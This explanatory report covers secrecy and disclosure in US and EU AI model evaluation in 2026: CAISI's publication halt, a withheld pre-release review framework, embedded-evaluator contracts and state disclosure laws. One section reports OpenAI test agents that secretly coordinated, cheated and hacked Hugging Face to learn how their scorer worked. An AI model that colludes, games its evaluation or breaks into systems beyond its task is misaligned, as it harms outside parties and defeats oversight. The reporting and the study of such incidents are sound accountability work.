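The Biden administration founded CAISI as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it at the start of President Trump's second term. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. The public cannot have seen all of them, because some concerned models that developers had not yet released. Developers often gave CAISI models with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the models could do without restrictions.

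CAISI's best-known public evaluations concern Chinese models. It reported on several DeepSeek models in September 2025 and on DeepSeek's V4 Pro in May 2026. In the V4 Pro report, CAISI published the scores and its method but kept the questions of one programming test private.

The government began to withdraw information before Trump signed any order. On May 11 the link to the announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI led to an error page, and later to CAISI's home page, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, that White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they completed an executive order. Removing the announcement did not keep any test results secret, because it contained none.

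### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on June 2, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar one. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press reported that the president had worried the earlier policy could dull America's technological edge. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create two things:

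- **A classified benchmarking process.** Officials would use it to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
- **A voluntary framework.** Developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government early access to it, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who would receive it before everyone else.

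The order put the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security in charge. It gave the final decision on coverage to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks. The three departments had to consult Commerce through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, but the order does not mention CAISI.

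Under the order, the government can get a model up to 30 days before the developer plans to give it to other trusted partners, though press accounts usually describe the period as up to 30 days before public release. If a company planned to supply trusted partners on September 1 and the public on October 1, the government could have the model from August 2, two months before the public.

Officials may share the classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, read the order as also letting the NSA director decide whether to share them. The wording is ambiguous, but the sentence about the director's decision more naturally refers to which models are covered.

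The classified process under the order covers only cyber capabilities, whereas CAISI had also tested models' skill in mathematics, natural science and software engineering. The order does not forbid CAISI to publish results in those other areas, nor does it make the voluntary framework secret.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or other required permission for developing or releasing AI models. This limits what officials can do under that section, but not their powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, Commerce used export law to require licences for two of Anthropic's models, which companies would have had reason to consider when deciding whether to volunteer their next models.

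### The instruction to CAISI

The Wall Street Journal reported on June 9 that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect. The paper's anonymous sources named one of the officials as National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who runs the White House office for cyber policy. He and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for testing to give more weight to security.

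Other officials resented Cairncross's growing influence. They thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national security memo that the White House published the same week as the order also did not mention CAISI in its section on AI threats. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, warned instead that overzealous testing by any group could slow the release of new models.

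Cairncross may already have had some authority over the centre. In October, Reuters relayed a report by the news site The Information that Lutnick had invited him and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to help manage it about six months earlier. That would have been around April, before the dispute over publication. The source was a senior official at Commerce, the department that was losing control of the centre.

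OpenAI defended CAISI to administration officials. The company had worked with CAISI's testers since the Biden administration, and analysts thought security officials might delay releases they considered risky. OpenAI therefore had commercial reasons to prefer the civilian testers, whether or not they served the public better.

A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI policy and that Cairncross was doing excellent work, but she did not explain why CAISI had to stop publishing. The reported reason was that officials were still putting the order into effect, which implied that the halt would be temporary. But they had finished the framework by August 1, and the restriction stayed in place.

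### Budd's letter and the July assessment

In a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26, Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role in testing but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had shown the public how Chinese models compare with American ones. He also said CAISI's report on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

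These arguments are strongest for Chinese open-weight models. Anyone can download and test V4 Pro, so CAISI can report on it without breaking a developer's confidence, and attackers learn little from its reports that they could not find out themselves. But American developers give CAISI unreleased models voluntarily, and may stop if it publishes results they want to keep private. Budd's qualification allows for this difference.

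The day before he wrote, the House Science Committee had advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A law would make it harder for a president to abolish CAISI, but would protect its publications only if Congress included a provision to do so.

CAISI published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July, so reports that it had stopped publishing altogether in June were overstated. Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the halt or approved this one assessment, but they have not said which.

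An exemption for Chinese models would be easy to defend on security grounds, but it would leave the public with government tests of Chinese models and mostly companies' own tests of American ones. The July assessment did not make American companies look better, though, since it found that Chinese models lagged by less than CAISI had found in May.

### The framework stays private

On August 3 a White House official said that the administration had completed the voluntary framework by its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official would not describe the contents, and said that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

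The next day, officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Three people told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). Nobody outside the process, including allied governments, knew whether a foreign government could become a trusted partner and receive new models early.

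People who had attended soon described parts of the framework to reporters. Axios reported that the framework did not clearly define the "state of the art" abilities or the national security risks that bring a closed model under review. Several officials would share the review, so no single office would be responsible for it. Companies with less advanced models would probably not take part.

Officials also asked companies to submit models that were almost ready for release. Testers would examine something close to what customers receive, but the developer would have less time to fix a serious problem. A late review also misses dangers that arise while a company is testing a model internally. During an internal evaluation in July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Some of the agents were running an unreleased model.

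The framework excludes open models, but officials told companies that they might add them later, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Some people at the meeting complained that they had learned little about how the reviews would work, while others thought this was natural for rules that would change with the technology.

Companies began using the process anyway. In early September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted its new Astra model for review, and he called the process "productive", CBS News reported. The public could not tell what the reviewers had tested or whether they had found anything.

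### The freedom-of-information lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which must release them unless an exemption applies. On August 7 Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework and related records. According to a declaration the group filed in court, it requested fast treatment, but Cairncross's office replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because it had few people to search for the records.

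The group sued on September 1. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asked for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms on which they took part, and the legal authority for the programme. It expressly did not ask for the classified benchmarks or the threshold for covered models. The group argued that delay would make the records useless, because developers release new models every few weeks or months and each review would be over before the public knew the rules.

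The complaint also concerned GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the government launched in July to collect reports of software flaws and coordinate repairs. The clearinghouse depends partly on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. Those protections were due to expire on September 30, and Protect Democracy wanted Congress to see how the clearinghouse worked before deciding whether to extend them.

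Kratsios's office released 132 pages within two weeks. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest. The pages did show that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. On September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records.

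On October 30 the government refused to release any of the records it had found in those categories, despite an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It supplied an index that described the withheld records in general terms. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a report on a small website that covers AI controversies, summarises the index:

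| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security; the 2015 cyber law; confidential government deliberations and legal advice |
| A draft executive order, dated May 24, with a discussion of legal authority | 7 | Confidential government deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could receive a model early | 46 | National security; the 2015 cyber law; confidential business information |

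The national security claim is hard to reconcile with what the White House official said in August. By law, that exemption protects only properly classified information. Axios had quoted the official on why the administration would not "broadcast" unclassified material, and Protect Democracy took the remark as an admission that the framework was unclassified. The exemption would not apply unless the official was mistaken or someone classified the document later. In its October letter, the government said disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security" but did not explain how.

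The government's other grounds are also easier to defend for some records than for others. It said it drew the names of trusted partners from companies' confidential customer lists, which are a recognisable business secret. The protection for internal deliberations covers advice officials exchange before making a decision, so it fits the draft order much better than a finished framework. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, filed his own request for the framework and called final decisions like this "textbook public records". The government also invoked the confidentiality of presidential communications, which could protect a finished document if it was part of advice to the president.

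The index lists no GOLD EAGLE participation terms, and its only record on legal authority is a draft of the order Trump later signed. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims by November 6.

### CAISI in November 2026

The testing centre had also lost several leaders. In April, the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he became director. Some officials linked this to the administration's dispute with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Arvind Raman, an engineer who leads NIST, has been acting director since then.

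By November the centre, now called CAISSI, still had no permanent director. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office (published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). In October The Information had reported a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross.

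Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others expect the centre to gain influence, and perhaps money, if it is closer to the president. Both could happen. A better-funded centre could run more and harder tests, but if its results stayed secret, nobody outside the government could tell whether officials had altered them. The Associated Press contrasted this with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars into walls and publish what they learn.

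### Which information needs secrecy?

The Daily Signal reported that the administration's defenders gave two reasons in August for withholding the framework: disclosure could harm national security, and the document was still changing. The second reason is weak, because the government often publishes rules it expects to revise. BIS published its November 2026 rule on rented computing while still inviting comments on it.

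National security is a better reason for some items than for others:

| Item | Harm from publishing it | Use to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber test questions and working attacks | High: attackers could copy the methods, and developers could train models on the questions | Independent experts could find mistakes |
| Scores for unreleased models | Moderate: rivals would learn how far a developer had got | Defenders could prepare |
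| Threshold for covered models | Probably low, if it is a score on a test that stays secret | Developers could tell whether their models are covered |
| Names of trusted partners | Moderate: attackers would learn who has powerful models | The public could look for favouritism |
| Criteria for choosing partners | Low | Excluded companies could learn how to qualify |
| Definitions and review procedure | Low | Congress and researchers could judge whether the process makes sense |
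| Legal authority | Low | Courts and Congress could check it |

The threshold is the least clear case. A developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. But the framework is voluntary, so a developer can also avoid review by declining to take part. Protect Democracy did not ask for the threshold, perhaps because the executive order placed it inside the classified process.

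Many critics accept some secrecy about the tests themselves. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but there is "no good reason to hide how the program works". In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) also accepts that officials should hide details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but he sees no reason to hide their criteria or how they define a covered model or "state of the art".

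Londoño argues that a government evaluation is useful because it gives the public a second opinion on a developer's claims, which a secret evaluation cannot do. If the evaluation is secret, people may suspect that officials approved or rejected a model because its developer has political friends or enemies. He also asks who would be liable if a developer made a false safety claim, the government approved the model anyway, and the model then caused damage. The leaked details do not cover this case.

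In a Semafor column, Reed Albergotti offers a defence that depends less on the danger of publication. He argues that critics expect too much from the framework, because nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe and so the government is not hiding a reliable safety test. The reviews mainly give officials early knowledge of new models' cyber abilities, and he would keep that knowledge private. He compares the state of AI safety to aviation in the 1920s, decades before regulation and better engineering made flying safe.

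This is a reasonable argument for keeping the findings secret, but a weak one for hiding seven pages of procedure, from which an adversary would learn little about any particular model. If the review is not a safety test, publishing the procedure would also help customers understand that a reviewed model may still be dangerous.

The Center for Democracy and Technology and one other organisation led a letter to Trump on September 9. The 28 signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government may need to withhold parts of the framework, but asks it to publish the standards, requirements and structure. The signatories also argued that Congress needed the framework because it was considering its own AI laws.

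Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, was less willing to leave the tests secret. She objected that the public could not judge whether the benchmarks were relevant or good, or see which companies had helped shape the framework. Publishing the procedure alone would not let the public judge the benchmarks.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers fear customers will come to prefer "government-approved" closed models from the largest companies. Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model at all. Exclusion may also help them, because they avoid the burden of a review, but neither the harm nor the benefit has been measured. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto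 licensing regime". The executive order rules out a formal licence, but if large customers begin to insist on reviewed models, a developer that officials do not invite would be at a disadvantage and would have no published criteria to meet.

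## Who decides what companies and outside evaluators publish

The US government keeps most of its own findings secret, so the public learns what American models can do mainly from the companies that sell them and from outside evaluators who work under terms those companies set. In 2025 people complained that some risk reports were late or missing. By late 2026 the dispute was about who made the final decision on the reports' contents.

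### How a system card reaches the public

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), findings about a new model reach the public roughly like this:

1. OpenAI's staff test early versions of the model and invite outside groups to do the same. Some outsiders get versions with fewer safeguards, or may read the model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem.
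2. OpenAI publishes a system card, which includes its own summaries of what the outsiders found.
3. Outsiders who want to publish a fuller account submit it to OpenAI, which checks it for confidential information and factual errors and must approve it.

OpenAI was more open about disagreements when it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in 2025. Outside experts reviewed its tests of how dangerous the model could become if a malicious user trained it further. OpenAI recorded which of their recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others.

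A system card can also explain how to read its scores. OpenAI's August 2026 system card, *GPT-5.6 August update*, explains that the company measured dangerous capabilities at the highest reasoning effort to find the upper limit of what the models can do. It measured safe behaviour at the lowest effort because most people use the models that way.

Omissions from a card are harder to see. In its 2025 card for the o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI described the training data in one sentence, as a mixture of public information and information from partners, users and human trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes this sentence and gives OpenAI a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires data. OpenAI's sentence gives no reason for the lack of detail. The company may have been vague to keep its methods from rivals, or because publishers were suing it over copyright.

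In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, as Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reported that May. Companies had promised the Biden White House that they would publish reports on all significant new public models, though the promise arguably didn't require them to do so on the day of release. For weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for dangerous abilities.

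Some jurisdictions have since made such reports a legal requirement, and OpenAI published a card even for its August 2026 update. A paragraph left out of a report is harder for readers to notice than a missing report.

### What evaluators agree to

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers in November 2025. The contracts treat these things as confidential:

- anything the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business or technology,
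- the evaluator's own work,
- the outputs of any model that is not yet public when the evaluator wants to publish, and
- the terms of the contract.

Evaluators may publish non-commercial research if OpenAI approves it in writing first. An evaluator that finds an unreleased model deceives its testers has a better chance of getting permission to publish if OpenAI later releases the model. If OpenAI only ever uses the model internally, the finding can stay secret much longer. One of the excerpts ends most confidentiality obligations after two years but protects trade secrets for as long as they remain secret.

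Companies have reason to want such terms, because an embedded evaluator could carry valuable information to a rival. Reuters reported that companies and evaluators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Both measures would make evaluations worse. Employees may be less frank about a safety problem when a colleague is listening. A ban on working for two companies at once would do harm because there are so few evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported, for example, that METR investigated an incident at OpenAI and then began investigating one at Anthropic. The ban would still allow consecutive jobs like these, but a long placement at one company would keep an experienced team away from the others.

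Evaluators also depend on the companies for money or access. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says payment never depends on the results. Some decline payment but still need the company to invite them back. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

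### The promises of September 2026

On September 12, Amodei called for AI companies to have embedded evaluators who can publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI added that evaluators should have "editorial independence", but that companies could still protect sensitive information.

Researchers then tried to define these promises in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 200 have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. They ask for five things:

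- Evaluators should be independent. No AI company should own them, and they should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.
- Each company should admit several evaluation organisations and let them report disagreements.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators, and evaluators should have funding that survives an unwelcome result.
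- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, except to customers' sensitive data.

The signatories would let a company redact a report for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Avoiding embarrassment is not a permitted reason, but a company can interpret "intellectual property" broadly. Some signatories run evaluation organisations and would benefit from the demand for evaluations that the letter could create.

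On September 29, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement with President Trump. The companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". It does not specify how the reviews should work, so a company could apparently keep the pledge without sharing the auditor's report outside the company.

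### The October negotiations

In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought much more control over what embedded evaluators could publish than their public promises implied. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies wanted strict editorial control as late as October 5. One person said the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed by October 8.

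Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides got to know each other. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise, since a company that can refuse to approve a report has editorial control over it.

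OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It told Reuters that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. But the contract excerpts it had published a year earlier required its written approval before any publication. OpenAI may have offered embedded evaluators better terms, though a right to redact differs little from a right to approve if the company alone decides what is confidential.

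Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. That relationship appears to breach the open letter's condition on other business. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits, which would use their own money.

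### The Hugging Face reports

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face grew out of a test of how well OpenAI's agents could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Some had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they looked for ways to cheat. About 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

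OpenAI invited METR to investigate, together with a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI. On August 26 OpenAI published a 37-page report, and the outside investigators published a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators did not see OpenAI's report beforehand or check its claims.

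Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. After they pointed out problems with the data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, and on the last visit it gave them a more complete set of transcripts. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

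OpenAI had agreed from the start that they could describe the general scope and terms of their work. It could remove any other non-public information. The report notes these changes:

| Material | What happened to it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 verbatim extracts from agents' chains of thought, in a private report to OpenAI | OpenAI allowed 30, and the investigators paraphrased others | Intellectual property |
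| Part of the name of an agent that coordinated much of the cheating | The investigators replaced it with "[big]" | Intellectual property |
| Some figures connected with the length of the transcripts | OpenAI removed them | Intellectual property |
| Structure, emphasis, clarity and tone | The investigators made edits | Feedback from OpenAI |

The investigators say that, apart from what they note in the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, which they stand by. They also admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Some of the report's restraint therefore came from the investigators themselves. The report puts paraphrases in curly brackets but does not mark any sentences the investigators chose to soften.

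OpenAI also limited the report by setting its scope, which excluded earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and how OpenAI investigated and planned to fix the problem. The investigators could therefore explain much of what the agents did, but not judge how well the company responded.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If he is right, a voluntary investigation of one incident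 shows the public only a small part of what happened.

### Misuse, trade secrets and embarrassment

A company may withhold a finding because criminals could use it, competitors could copy it, or it makes the company look bad. The open letter's signatories accept misuse and trade secrets as reasons for redaction. Companies do not openly claim a right to hide bad news, but they can call it confidential. A person with knowledge of past dealings with AI companies told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risks.

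The reasons for the limit of 30 extracts, for example, are hard to separate. OpenAI has a commercial reason to protect chains of thought, because competitors could use them for distillation, but the missing extracts would be too few to help competitors much. Extracts in which OpenAI's agents reasoned about cheating would also have made unflattering headlines. But someone who has not seen the extracts cannot rule out that their exact wording reveals something about OpenAI's training methods that a paraphrase hides.

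Outsiders can still look for clues about whether a company's reason for a redaction is true. A security redaction should become unnecessary once the company has fixed the flaw, and a trade secret loses its value once rivals know it. Restoring the missing text later therefore supports the company's original explanation, which is a good argument for the time limit in the open letter. A company also looks suspicious if it publishes transcripts that show its safeguards working but calls similar transcripts secret when the safeguards fail.

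A company can usually prevent misuse or protect a trade secret by removing specifics and leaving the general finding. If it objects to a sentence as general as "the model tried to hide what it had done", it is more likely to be worried about its reputation.

A better check is for someone independent to read the full text. The non-profit Transluce, which OpenAI has since admitted as an embedded evaluator, will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but part of the organisation under review.

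### Embedded evaluation in late 2026

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors and said the agreements would help it meet its commitments under the White House accord. The blogger thezvi quotes much of the announcement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Two of the assessors published their own accounts of the terms: Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

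| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the employees they may interview |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
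| Goodfire | Studies the inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. The report cannot include results about internal models, which is a serious gap. A similar ban would have prevented METR and Redwood from reporting much of what they found about the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack.

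In Apollo's terms, OpenAI promises not to request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer says a manager ignored a warning, and there is no written record, OpenAI can keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions.

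Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual assessors. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Transluce says the screening covers security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are reasonable concerns, though OpenAI could also use it to keep out a critic.

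The criticism was sharper because OpenAI had recently fired three safety employees, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Evaluators who rely on interviews will learn less from frightened staff, even if OpenAI redacts nothing.

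Governments have left most of these terms to the companies. The EU's AI Office has asked for experts' views on embedded evaluations, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. By early December Amodei had published a second essay that made proposals for AI legislation and described steps Anthropic had taken on its own, as thezvi reported in *AI #197*. Transluce's pilot was due to start in early December. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it in early 2027 with a longer assessment, which would include information on how test results affect OpenAI's decisions to release models.

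## Laws that require disclosure and what they let developers withhold

OpenAI and Anthropic can negotiate what outside evaluators publish, but some laws now require the companies themselves to report on their models. California has had such a law since January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The European Union relies more on detailed reports that only regulators see.

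### What the four regimes require

The three state laws share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "the same core regulatory template", which California adopted first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They can publish this information in a system card.

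SB 53 treats giving a model only to selected partners as a release, so the developer still has to produce the report. The exception is access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so a company might try to describe its early partners as evaluators.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. Epoch AI's estimates put OpenAI's GPT-5 and the largest Chinese models of October 2026 between the two thresholds, so the EU's rules would presumably cover them and California's would not. The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

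The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes one way to meet these duties. Under its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a developer sends a full "Model Report" to the European Commission's AI Office and publishes a summary if the risks call for one. A developer that does not sign the code must show in some other way that it complies with the act.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code) |
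|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with some duties from January 2028 | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Published | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments with each new model | Safety framework; transparency reports | The same as California, plus a yearly outside audit | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where needed to assess or reduce risks |
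| Told only to authorities | Incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | Incidents; further disclosures by large developers | Incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | Full framework and Model Report; incidents |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Follows California's template | For audits: trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | For the public: safeguards and commercial secrets. For the AI Office: national security laws only |
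| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

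*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, describes New York's law as "a marked departure" from California's, partly because of its shorter deadline. New York's law also lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write further rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections included in earlier drafts.

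The European penalty is by far the most serious for a large developer. A company with $20 billion in annual turnover could owe the EU up to $600 million, while a single violation in California would cost it at most $1 million. The California bill originally set a maximum of $10 million, but legislators lowered it late in the process, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Fines for several violations can add up, and a lawsuit by the state's attorney general would also bring bad publicity. Still, a company that expected to lose a large customer over a report might decide that paying the fine would cost less.

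### Who checks the redactions

Under SB 53, a developer may redact only what is "necessary" to protect something the law lists, and the list does not include the developer's reputation. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full text for five years. Unlike the open letter on embedded evaluators, SB 53 sets no time limit on redactions, so a developer never has to restore the missing text.

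The rule also covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law. METR and Redwood wrote their own report on the Hugging Face attack, so SB 53 did not require OpenAI to justify what it removed. A company can therefore follow the law in its own system card and still keep an outsider's more detailed findings private.

Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and letting the auditor read unredacted versions of everything they have published under the act. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer's payment for the audit may not depend on the result. The developer must post a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days, as McDermott Will & Schulte's *Illinois advances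 frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains.

An auditor can notice when a company has called an unflattering result a trade secret, which ordinary readers cannot do. However, the audit mainly checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. The auditor does not necessarily repeat the tests. The ban on financial interests may also allow other business ties, such as the joint business group between Anthropic and the owner of its first embedded evaluator.

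### One finding in California and in the EU

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue has trained a model above both thresholds. Its testers find that the model can guide a moderately skilled criminal, step by step, through breaking into a hospital's computer network.

In California, the company may not have to report the finding to anyone. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Expert-level help for a human counts if it concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In this example a criminal directs the attack, so the finding probably falls outside the definition,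 even if the model's advice is very good.

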